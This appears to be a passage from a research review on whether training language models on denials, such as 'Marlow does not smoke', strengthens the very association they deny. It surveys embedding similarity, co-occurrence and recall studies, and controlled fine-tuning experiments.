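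The earlier paper *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (Ali, Sun and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result using GloVe, another set of ordinary embeddings, in which the nearest neighbour of "large" is "small". Its method reached F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.84 to 0.89. This result calls for caution, because the method still scored 0.70 to 0.77 when random numbers replaced the embeddings. Half of the pairs were antonyms, so calling every pair an antonym would have scored 0.67. The embeddings account for most, but not all, of the improvement over that baseline.

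Counter-fitting, a 2016 method that Tosun and colleagues describe briefly, also separates opposites. It adjusts trained embeddings so that known antonyms move apart and known synonyms move together. It needs a list of these pairs, which adds outside knowledge. The map that Samenko and colleagues trained also needed labelled pairs, but it worked for words that were not among them, so it is better evidence that the original vectors already contained the distinction.

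### Opposite words and negated sentences

A more basic problem is that antonyms are the wrong comparison for the association argument. "Hot" and "cold" are close because they fill the same slot in a sentence. Their closeness doesn't show whether a model represents "Marlow smokes" and "Marlow does not smoke" in nearly the same way. If anything, it suggests a different error that involves no negation marker, in which training on "the water is hot" makes a model more likely to write "the water is cold".

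Word embeddings of this kind don't represent sentences. Adding up the vectors of a sentence's words loses their order, so "Marlow smokes but Vera does not" and "Vera smokes but Marlow does not" would have the same sum.

A transformer also starts with one fixed vector per token, but its layers then recompute each vector using the surrounding text and its order. According to *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024), the main difference is that a static method gives each word one vector, while a model like BERT usually gives it several. So the vector at "smoke" can differ depending on whether a "not" came before it. The training task also differs, because skip-gram only has to predict which words occur nearby, in any order.

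### Sentences and their negations

Sentence-embedding models provide a closer test. These models, mostly transformers, turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search, so one can compare a sentence directly with its negation.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their negations and paraphrases in eight recent models. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", one model gave a similarity of 0.82 with a good paraphrase and 0.94 with the negation. Over a large set of sentences, the models put a sentence closer to its negation than to an unrelated sentence in 99% of cases. This is reasonable, since a sentence and its negation are about the same thing and a search engine should treat them as related. The comparison with true paraphrases is more informative, and the models put the paraphrase closer than the negation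 in 77% of cases.

Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which the model has to pick the right paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. Two older models averaged 33%, the same as guessing. The eight newer ones averaged 59%, and the best model tested, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, reached 82%. Cao then used 200 training examples to give more weight to the entries of each vector that helped to distinguish negations, leaving the models unchanged. The average for the eight newer models rose to 74%. As with the antonyms, the vectors already contained much of the information, but plain cosine similarity gave it too little weight.

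These comparisons, however, confound negation with wording, because a negation usually keeps nearly all the words of the original, while a paraphrase replaces many of them. A model that is sensitive to wording will then seem unable to detect negation even if it can. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested this by varying how many words the reversals and paraphrases shared with the original. When he compared closely worded reversals with loosely worded paraphrases, every reversal scored as more similar than every paraphrase in 13 of 18 tests. When both shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest models separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, but the model used in the one deployed system he examined was still at chance.

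That system was supposed to detect when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning, and it caught none of 56 such changes. It gave a similarity of 0.96 to two instructions that differed in whether to "withhold" or "administer" a study drug. But these are opposite verbs in the same slot, so this is the old antonym problem rather than a case of a model ignoring "not". The system was worse at detecting a change from "must" to "should" than at detecting negations. Frias's study is small, with ten pairs in each condition and one person labelling them, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The confound he identifies would affect any comparison of this type, including Cao's 77%.

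Two vectors can also differ substantially despite a high cosine similarity. If they have equal length and a cosine of 0.96, they differ by about 28% of that length, since √(2 × (1 − 0.96)) ≈ 0.28. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long, nearly identical sentences had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98, which for vectors of equal length is still a difference of 20%. If that difference always points in roughly the same direction, a later step can easily detect it.

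Models that embed text and images together provide some evidence that embeddings encode negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how much adding "not" in front of a concept changes a text's vector. The change was 31% of the vector's length, and the changes for different concepts pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. The paper concludes that these models do encode negation but that the similarity score does not use it.

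A consistent "not" direction isn't enough, though, because a model also has to represent what the "not" applies to. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that, in two models that match text to audio recordings, the embeddings preserved which sounds a query mentioned better than which sound it excluded. In one of them, WAVE-7B, changing which sound was negated left the similarity at 0.90. Both models still scored recordings that contained the unwanted sound higher than those that didn't. This is much like what the additive toy model would do, and among these results it best supports the association argument.

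This evidence still concerns models whose training rewards matching texts by topic, or texts with images and sounds. Many of their training examples do little to make them distinguish "dogs barking" from "no dogs barking", whereas next-token training often penalises a model for confusing the two. The closeness of embeddings is also only indirect evidence about spillover. If a language model's own representations of a sentence and its negation were as close as many of these embeddings, large spillover would be possible, but a small, consistent difference between them could be enough to prevent it.

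## How often a fact is mentioned and how well it is recalled

Skip-gram treats a denial as one more pairing of X with Y. If large language models learned facts the same way, their answers would depend on how often two names appear in the same text, regardless of whether the text asserts or denies a link between them. Several groups have counted the training texts that mention both names and compared the counts with what models recall. The relationship is strong, but the counts mix assertions, denials and passing mentions, so they are weaker evidence for the association argument than they first seem.

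### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took quiz questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the entity in the question (Dante) and the entity in the answer (Florence). They found these documents by running an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text.

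Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents that mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents contained both entities, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. How often the entities appear together seems to matter more than how often each appears. Among questions with fewer than five shared documents, accuracy didn't correlate with the number of documents about either entity alone. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest shared documents, which suggests that the model's lower accuracy on rare facts isn't just because those questions are harder.

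To test whether the documents cause the recall, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web text, and a second one on C4 with some documents removed. They sampled 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document that contained both entities, about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. The gap was small on questions that had lost few, because the first model did poorly on those too. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain part of the drop.

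This is good evidence that models need documents containing both entities, but the deletion removed such documents whether or not they answered the question. Kandpal and colleagues read one randomly chosen document for each of 300 questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% contained nothing relevant. We therefore can't tell from the retraining whether documents that merely mention Dante and Florence contribute anything.

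### Errors that follow the counts

A model that relied only on how many documents two names share would answer wrongly whenever a wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the right one did. In a hypothetical example from *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023), "Canada" appears with "Toronto" in 246 documents and with "Ottawa" in only 19, so such a model would name Toronto as the capital. Kang and Choi found real errors like this in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training data. GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 shared documents) instead of Nokia (1,744), and France as the country that produced *La Promesse* (3,420) instead of Belgium (87).

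In a minority of GPT-J's failures (38%), its answer appeared in more of the documents about the subject than the right answer did. This share was 0% where every document about the subject also named the right answer, and 95% where almost none did. These extremes are partly arithmetic, because a wrong answer cannot appear in more documents than a right answer that is in all of them, and can easily do so when the right answer is in almost none.

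Still, counting is accurate enough that training can favor it. When Kang and Choi limited the choices to words that are correct answers for some subject of the same relation, a program that always picked the word sharing the most documents with the subject got about 60% right, as many as GPT-J. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries tend to appear more often in the training data of the open model OLMo-2-13B (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model can guess which of two countries is larger by how often it has seen each name.

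Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate how much such shortcuts affect predictions. They tested three hypotheses about how a model fills the blank in "Barack Obama was born in ___":

- **Exact match:** it repeats the word from a training sentence with exactly this wording.
- **Pattern and object:** it picks the word that most often goes with "was born in", whoever the subject is.
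- **Subject and object:** it picks the word that most often shares a sentence with "Barack Obama", whatever the relation is.

Retraining models on data with altered counts would have been too expensive, so the researchers drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables they assume affect which others. The graph determines what to hold constant when comparing the predictions of existing models. For the subject–object hypothesis, they compared the object that appears in the most sentences with a subject to the object that appears in the second most, adjusting for the size of the counts. For example, the browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. They also used 194 "anti-patterns", which ask for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "X was bought by Y" in place of "X was originally aired on Y". A model that ignored the relation would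 give the same answer to both.

The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. The MultiBERTs row is an average over 25 copies of BERT-base, each trained from a different random starting point.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern and object | Subject and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
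| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Appearing most often with the subject made an object about 18.5 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's prediction. On the same test, a program that always gave the true answer would score 0.2, and untrained networks scored close to zero. The effect differed greatly between relations. In the MultiBERTs, it was about 2 points for places of birth and 58 for capitals.

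These estimates are reliable only if the graph is correct. When a subject and an object appear together in many sentences, it is usually because many of those sentences assert something true about the pair. The subject–object estimate does not hold the number of assertions constant, so we can't use it to determine whether the same number of sentences without an assertion would have had the same effect.

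Some of the anti-patterns contain a "not". In one example from Elazar and colleagues, the model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France". This mistake is consistent with the association argument, but a model that had read only affirmative sentences about Paris and France could also make it by failing to use the "not" in its prompt.

Better models may be less prone to such errors. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models could recall the ID codes of concepts in ontologies, which are formal catalogues of terms. Wrong answers from Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to be codes that are common on the web. This tendency was marginal in GPT-3.5 and absent in GPT-4, although more frequent codes were still easier to recall. Kang and Choi likewise found that the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated with co-occurrence, though they had to use counts from another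 data set because the models' training data is unpublished. How often a fact appears in the training data can thus affect whether a model recalls it, even if the model's wrong answers don't favor the most frequent words.

### Frequency and recall in newer work

The basic finding has held up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of them. They fitted the accuracy of the references with

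quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and for 74% to 94% within single families. S comes from a catalogue and not from training text, and a topic with more works also has more facts to learn, so this is indirect evidence about any particular fact.

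Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, built a much more precise tool for tracing mentions in training data. They labelled which entity each name, description or pronoun in English Wikipedia refers to. In an article about a quarterback, for instance, they labelled "the team" as the Buffalo Bills. They then trained 12 models, with up to a billion parameters, on Wikipedia, and could look up every passage that mentions two given entities and the training step at which a model saw it. The number of passages with both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number with either one, or the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages.

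Frequency only partly explained recall, however. Over stretches of 20,000 training steps, the largest model learned 8% of the facts that appeared at most ten times and forgot about 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. Among very frequent facts, it was better at recalling those whose passages more often named both entities explicitly.

One of their experiments doesn't fit a simple association account, in which texts containing both "France" and "Rome" just make "Rome" a more likely answer to questions about France. They put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the model repeated it when asked to complete the same sentence. The model was less likely to repeat the false statement when the two names co-occurred frequently, though the association account predicts the opposite. Perhaps a model trained on many texts about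 France and Rome has also learned how they are related, including that Rome isn't the capital. Pairs that co-occur frequently may differ in other ways too, and this experiment, too, tested the effect of a statement in the prompt, not in the training data.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that, among facts whose entities appear together about equally often, accuracy is higher when those appearances make up a larger share of everything written about the subject. A fine-tuning set that mentions Marlow only in connection with smoking is an extreme case, so judging by counts alone, we would expect a strong effect. But *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports from experiments with synthetic text that models need to see a fact in several different wordings before they can answer questions about it. Hundreds of varied denials could therefore change the answer to "Does Marlow smoke?" more than hundreds of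 copies of "Marlow does not smoke", which might have little effect in either direction.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models and found that they also tend to favour a memorised answer over a contradictory one in the prompt when the entity is more frequent, although this varied between models. But *MemoReason* (2026) found no clear effect of name frequency in a related test. It replaced the real names in documents with invented ones and asked OLMo-3-7B-Think questions about the text. Accuracy fell no more for documents with frequent names than for others (the correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). That test measures reasoning about a supplied text more than recall, so the result limits the frequency effect without refuting it.

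### Tracing an answer to its training text

Researchers can also try to find the documents that influenced a model's answer, instead of counting the ones that ought to have. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. Their method, TrackStar, scores each passage with a measure closely related to K in the spillover formula. To check the scores, they trained the finished model for one more step on a high-scoring passage and measured how much more probable the answer became.

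The passages that most affected an answer often didn't state it. TrackStar was best at finding passages that raised the answer's probability, but BM25, the word-matching search method, was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Many of the influential passages did state the fact. Others supported the answer more loosely, such as by making a common entity more likely in general or by showing what kind of answer fits a relation. For example, a passage can make "USA" a more likely completion for Carleton College's location without saying that the college is there.

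This is some of the best evidence for the spillover that the association argument depends on, because it shows that text can make an answer more likely without asserting it. But as the models grew and trained on more text, the influential passages were increasingly the ones that stated the fact. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar shift, from passages that shared words to passages that shared themes. Text that doesn't state the fact may therefore have less influence in current models, which are far larger than 8 billion parameters.

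The study also doesn't isolate the effect of denials. For the web text, a separate model judged whether each passage supports the fact. A passage that denies the fact would rightly not count as support, but it would be grouped with passages that merely mention the entities.

### Why these counts can't settle the question

Recall depends on how often X and Y appear together, and the counting program counts a denial as one more joint appearance. This doesn't establish that a denial teaches the model that X does Y, because a denial may affect the model differently from other joint appearances.

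Most of the relevant mentions counted are probably affirmative, since people write that Dante was born in Florence far more often than they write that he wasn't. If so, we could learn almost nothing about denials from even very accurate total counts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 of every 100 relevant mentions are denials. The model then has the equivalent of 100 assertions if a denial works like an assertion, and 96 if each denial cancels one. BLOOM-176B gained roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, so the difference between 100 and 96 would change its accuracy by about 0.2 points. That is too small to see in these graphs, so they are equally compatible with a model that ignores "not" and one that understands it perfectly.

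The tests also ask about true facts, whereas denials in ordinary text are mostly of false claims. A sentence such as "Toronto is not the capital of Canada" adds to the count for Canada and Toronto, the wrong answer, but not to the count for Canada and Ottawa unless it also names Ottawa. The errors that Kang and Choi report are therefore more relevant than the overall correlation, and they suggest that text can make a model more likely to give a wrong answer without asserting that answer. Presumably few of the 5,167 documents that mention Bell Labs and Google claim that Google owns Bell Labs. But a passing mention of both companies doesn't indicate whether Google owns Bell Labs, whereas a denial does. A model could guess "Google" from passing mentions and still learn from a denial that the guess is wrong.

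Rarely mentioned facts are the most worrying case for someone like Marlow. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on such facts, explains that they give the model a weak and irregular training signal, and that the model can often lower its loss by predicting something generic. If a model saw only one or two denials that Marlow smokes in pretraining, it might learn only to associate Marlow with smoking. This is plausible, but none of the counts above test it.

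### A corpus study that would help

A better study would start with false claims, such as Toronto being the capital of Canada, and find every training passage that mentions both entities. It would then sort the passages into those that assert the claim (A), those that deny it (D) and those that only mention the two (M). The labels from LMEnt would make the search much easier, though Wikipedia may contain too few denials, and one would probably have to label a larger collection in the same way. For each claim, one could then ask the model the yes-or-no question and fit

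log p("yes") = a·log(1 + A) + d·log(1 + D) + m·log(1 + M) + controls

The controls would include how often each entity appears and how often the text gives the correct answer. A positive d would support the belief reading. Replacing the left side with log p("yes") − log p("no") would test the stronger dominance reading, since d would then be positive only if "yes" gained more than "no". If denials taught the model that X does not do Y, d should be negative in this second version. Comparing d with m would also be useful. If they were equal, a denial would have the same effect as a passing mention, despite the "not".

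Any method of sorting the passages into assertions and denials would have to be very accurate. If 980 of 1,000 passages assert a claim and 20 deny it, a classifier that is right 95% of the time on each kind would label 68 passages as denials, and 49 of those would really be assertions. These errors would make denials appear to strengthen belief even if denials weakened it.

The more serious difficulty is that people deny what others are likely to believe, so they have little reason to write that Winnipeg is not the capital of France. Claims with many denials will therefore tend to be plausible, and a model may favour them for that plausibility rather than because of the denials. Comparing the same claim before and after the model reads a batch of denials would remove much of this bias. The LMEnt models make that possible because they have checkpoints from throughout training and a record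 of the training data at each step. Another test, borrowed from Chang and colleagues, would train a finished model for one step on a single denial, then separately on the same passage without its "not", and compare the changes in "yes" and "no".

A study of natural text can only use the denials that people happened to write. Researchers who write their own training text can add or remove the "not" and keep everything else fixed. Counts of how often two terms appear together also don't show whether the text states a fact that connects them. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) is among the studies that separate co-occurrence from factual association.

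## Experiments that train models on controlled text

Researchers who write their own training text can invent the names in it, so the model starts out knowing nothing about them. They can then measure spillover directly, but several of the most informative experiments use assertions as training text, so we can only infer from them what training on denials would do.

### Subjects that appear only in denials

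*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* tested ready-made models and also trained BERT from scratch on a tiny artificial language. Its sentences took only two forms, "x is a" and "x is not a", in equal numbers, where x was one of 200 subjects and a was one of 20 adjectives. The adjectives formed ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". The subjects fell into ten groups of 20, and all members of a group had the same properties. If a group was good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true of every member. The training text contained only true sentences.

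The experiment trained BERT on every true sentence about 70% of the subjects. For the other 30%, it trained BERT on only the affirmative sentences or only the negated ones, then tested whether BERT could fill in blanks in the kind left out. Some subjects therefore appeared in training only in negated sentences. BERT could in principle complete the affirmative sentences about them correctly by generalizing from other subjects that anyone who is not bad is good, or by using what it had learned about the rest of the group.

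BERT correctly filled in 90% of the sentences it had trained on, but only 20% of unseen sentences. Both figures were the same for sentences with and without "not".

The 90% score shows that BERT can register a single "not", even though it is a small part of the sentence. For most subjects, the training data included all 20 adjectives equally often, ten after "is" and ten after "is not", so a model that ignored the "not" would have got only about half of those sentences right.

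The 20% accuracy favours the association argument because it is below chance. Ten of the 20 adjectives are correct in any blank, so choosing one at random would give 50%. If BERT always chose an adjective, it usually chose one of the ten wrong ones. For a subject that appeared only in denials, those ten are exactly the adjectives that the text denied. So after training on "x is not bad", BERT would usually have completed "x is" with "bad" or another denied adjective. This fits the paper's suggestion that BERT fills a blank by analogy with the most similar sentence in its training text, which may well have the opposite polarity.

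However, in the paper's appendix, accuracy on what seems to be the same test levels off at around 50% for unseen sentences, which is no better than guessing. The difference matters because, in terms of the toy model, we would expect 20% if the two frames share parameters and 50% if they are separate. A model that drew the right conclusion from the denials would score well above 50%, and BERT did not do so by either figure.

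If the 20% figure is right, the topic reading and the belief reading both hold for these subjects. BERT fills a single blank, so "not" can't take probability away from the adjectives after "x is", and nothing offsets the spillover. The results still don't support the dominance reading, because BERT put a denied adjective after "x is" at most 80% of the time, compared with about 90% after "x is not". These results come from a model with a vocabulary of 349 tokens that went through its small training set 2,000 times and learned about "not" only from these sentences, whereas a pretrained model has already learned far more about the word.

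*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) includes a side experiment on Pythia, a pretrained open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers gave famous people random strings as aliases, then fine-tuned the model on some sentences like "xyz is Cleopatra" and others like "xyz is not Cleopatra". When asked for the name behind an alias, the model was better at giving the name from the sentence if that sentence had used "is". Training on "is" gave no such advantage on questions about the person, such as which country they lived in.

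This is close to the comparison we want, and it shows that training on a denial does not always have the same effect as training on an assertion. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues report it in a footnote without any numbers. They also don't say how the "is not" sentences compared with no training at all, so "xyz is not Cleopatra" may have made the model more or less likely to answer "Cleopatra". The lack of a difference on the other questions is even harder to interpret. The "not" may have had no effect on them, or neither kind of sentence may have taught the model enough to answer them. I think the second is more likely, because this run included no practice questions.

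### Spillover from assertions to denials

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* measured spillover in the other direction and used much larger models. Its dataset describes 20 invented countries, their capitals, and an animal each capital is famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

Each fact appears in two types of text. The Narrative text states it in ten wordings, such as "Copperton is the capital of Andoria". The Referencing text only implies it. For example, some passages give each of several cities a colour and then give the capital of Andoria the same colour as Copperton. The colours and the other cities vary between passages, so a model can reliably predict the last colour only if it has learned which city is the capital.

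The study then uses two ratios to check what a model has learned. If h is the subject, r the relation, t the right answer and t′ a wrong answer of the same type, they are

comparison ratio = p(t | h, r) / p(t′ | h, r)

negation ratio = p(t | h, r) / p(t | h, not r)

For Andoria, both ratios start with the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is". The comparison ratio divides this by the probability of another city's name after the same words. The negation ratio divides it by the probability of "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not". A model that has only learned to associate Andoria with Copperton should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1.

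After training on the Narrative text, LLaMA 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion) were much more likely to name the right city than other cities, but they were about as likely to name it after "is not" as after "is". After training on the Referencing text, they distinguished between the two phrases.

When trained on plain, repeated statements, these pretrained models seem to have first learned a crude association between X and Y, even though they had already learned about negation. They seem to have learned nothing more precise because this association was enough to predict the training text.

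The same models also had trouble using the facts. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on four kinds of question. The two-step question asks which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, so the model has to combine two facts it learned separately. The indirect questions compare two animals without naming them, for example by asking whether one city's famous animal runs faster than another's.

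| Model and training text | Direct question | Reversed question | Indirect question | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, Narrative | 100 | 52.5 | 65.0 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, Referencing | 100 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 7B, Narrative | 100 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B, Referencing | 95.0 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 81.2 |

The gap persisted in a larger model, LLaMA 3 70B, which scored 35.0% on the two-step question after training on the Narrative text and 91.2% after training on the Referencing text. The gap was also wide on a multiple-choice test, but I give that result less weight because the Referencing templates include multiple-choice questions of the same kind.

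Both texts contain only affirmative facts. The experiment shows that what a model learns to predict after "is" can carry over almost completely to "is not", but it doesn't show what training on "The capital city of Andoria is not Copperton" would do. There is some reason to expect similar spillover from denials, because K, which measures how much two contexts share, has the same size whichever context the model trains on. If "is" and "is not" share enough for training on an assertion to affect predictions after "is not", a small training step on a denial should also affect predictions after "is". But this argument covers only single steps, and K can change over a whole fine-tuning run.

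A negation ratio near 1 is also weaker evidence of shallow learning than it seems. "The capital city of Andoria is not" has many correct continuations, and people mostly deny things that someone might believe, so a model that knows the capital could reasonably give "Copperton" some probability there. The ratio doesn't show how the model would answer if asked whether Copperton is the capital. The two-step scores are better evidence that Narrative training produced something shallower than knowledge of the fact.

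### How far one text can spread

Spillover can also reach sentences about other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one strange text at a time and looked for effects on other subjects. One text claims that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also became more likely to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

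They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 such texts around 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain facts to fantastical stories, and some were just shuffled words. For each text, they took a fresh copy of the model and put the text in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, next to seven ordinary examples in each. They then measured how much more likely the keyword had become after a set of unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is":

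priming score = average over openings of [p(keyword | opening) after training / p(keyword | opening) before training]

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its own text before training. Texts usually caused priming if the model gave the keyword a probability below about 0.001, and caused very little if the probability was higher. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. It also held among the 110 texts for each single keyword, which all used the same openings, so it isn't an artefact of rare words having more room to rise. Three exposures, spaced 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. The effect was much weaker when the openings were about a different theme. The pattern was also much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it.

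The learning formula only partly explains this. The push on a word is almost the same whether its probability is 0.001 or 0.00001, but the rarer word needs that push for more steps before the model predicts it confidently, which gives the effect more time to spread. If this were the whole explanation, priming should increase with memorization of the text. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

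The priming score is also a ratio, so it can be very large while the keyword remains unlikely. For example, a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand is a hundredfold increase. In some cases, however, the keyword replaced an answer the model had previously favoured, and it appeared more often in text the model generated.

None of the 11 categories of text consists of denials. In the closest category, a friend returns from a strange planet or publishes a book "filled with nonsensical claims", such as that a ripe banana is vermilion. A reader would take this as a warning not to believe the claim. Sun and colleagues use the banana text to illustrate a remedy they tested on the strongest primers. This suggests, though they don't say so, that the warning did not prevent priming.

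I expect denials to cause this kind of priming too, because a keyword can be just as surprising after "not" as elsewhere. If the threshold applies to denials, an odd one such as "Marlow does not eat candles" should cause more priming than "Marlow does not smoke". But that result would support only a version of the topic reading.

### When a marker does control learning

In the experiments so far, the word "not" has done little to limit what a model learns. The main experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues shows that a short marker can limit it, at least to some extent. They began each sentence that linked an alias to a name with one of two tags, each a random six-character string. Because the tags were random, the model could learn what they meant only from the fine-tuning data.

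In the first stage, the model trained on these definitions and, as separate texts, on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the other tag always contradicted them. For instance, if a definition with the first tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, another text gave "queen" as the answer to what xyz did. In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases with either tag, without any questions or answers. The researchers then tested it on questions about those aliases.

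The model did better on new aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs, although the training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition. So the model had learned to predict both equally well, but made more use of those with the reliable tag when answering questions. This is a problem for the association argument's step from "training raises the probability of the text" to "training strengthens the link".

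Krasheninnikov and colleagues also compared the gradients of definitions with the gradients of questions about the same aliases. After the first stage, but before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the two were more closely aligned if the definition had the reliable tag. This is nearly a direct measurement of K, and it shows that K can depend on a marker whose meaning the model has learned. It is less clear why training produces this alignment. The effect shrank with larger batches, as one of their hypotheses predicts, but the model's general performance also fell.

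When definitions with either tag were right half the time, the model did not use the tag. When the tag was 95% reliable, the model relied on it more than on whether a particular definition agreed with the answers. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

The tag's position mattered too. The effect appeared when the tag came first or between the alias and the name, roughly where "not" stands in an English sentence. With the tag at the end, the effect disappeared on direct questions about the name and was weaker on other questions. This makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, so a tag at the end isn't part of the context from which it learns to predict the name. The result is also a reason to doubt that a disclaimer at the end of a text helps much.

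The model still picked up some association from false definitions, even when a tag always marked them as unreliable. In the first stage, these definitions made its answers slightly worse than having no definition at all, although the training answers also contradicted them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this is probably just association by proximity. On direct questions about the name, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before, led to even better answers than those with the reliable tag. This reversed when the researchers merged the two stages into one, and they have no explanation for it.

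Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) put a fixed string in front of useful training documents, where "useful" depended on how often the subject came up. The model then answered questions about those documents better, so here too a short piece of text affected how much the model learned from what followed.

Learning from a denial takes more than learning to disregard a definition tagged as unreliable. A model that learns nothing from such a definition has done the right thing, but a model trained on "Marlow does not smoke" should assign a lower probability to Marlow smoking, so merely preventing the association is not enough. Still, models see "not" far more often than any tag, which is a reason to expect it to work at least as well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that their tags may come to mean something like "is" and "is not", though they call this an interpretation and not an explanation.

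Each tag also applied to a whole sentence and always meant the same thing for the questions that followed. "Not", however, applies to part of a sentence and often doesn't deny the main point. In both "Marlow does not only smoke" and "Marlow does not smoke indoors", for example, Marlow probably smokes. A model that learned less from every sentence containing "not" would often be wrong.

Finally, in the first stage of the tag experiment, using the tag helped the model predict the answers. Using "not" gives no similar help when the fine-tuning set consists entirely of denials about Marlow. The model would have to rely on what it learned about "not" in earlier training, and the negation ratios suggest that this doesn't happen automatically, at least when it learns from assertions.

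### Making falsehood part of the training

In the second part of the artificial-language experiment, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* fine-tuned BERT to label sentences as true or false. The false sentences were true ones with a "not" added or removed. Ordinary text rarely includes false sentences marked as false. After this training, BERT's accuracy rose to 100%, including on facts from the test set. So the network could represent what "not" does and apply it to new cases, but training it to predict missing words hadn't led it to do so. Labelling a sentence is easier than filling in the right word, though, and nobody tested whether BERT got better at predicting missing words.

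The unlikelihood objective that Hosseini and colleagues used brings a similar signal into word prediction. For a word that would make a sentence false, it adds the penalty

loss = −log(1 − p(word | context))

This lowers the word's logit by an amount proportional to p, so the effect is strong when the model assigns the word a high probability and almost zero when that probability is already low.

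A model can't tell from an isolated sentence which word would make it false. Hosseini and colleagues therefore took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them with a program, and gave the model both versions together. For example, after "Humans have a rational soul", they penalized the model for predicting "soul" in "Humans do not have a rational ___". They also included pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first without adding "not", and trained the model to keep its predictions unchanged for those.

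The trained models were tested on negated facts from four sources, and an error was counted whenever a model's first choice was the word that made the sentence false. BERT-base's error rate fell from 21.4% to 11.9% on the hardest set and from 8.6% to 2.1% on another, while its accuracy on the affirmative versions hardly changed. When the penalty was applied without the affirmative sentence as a reference, it did no better than the extra training alone. On the larger version of BERT, the method didn't help at the same learning rate. At ten times that rate, errors fell somewhat, but so did accuracy on affirmative facts. The penalty therefore isn't a reliable fix even for models of that generation.

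The method also addresses a slightly different problem, because it teaches a model that already has the assertion in its context not to repeat the same word after "not". To learn properly from a denial, a model would instead need to be penalized for predicting "smoke" in the affirmative frame whenever it trains on "Marlow does not smoke".

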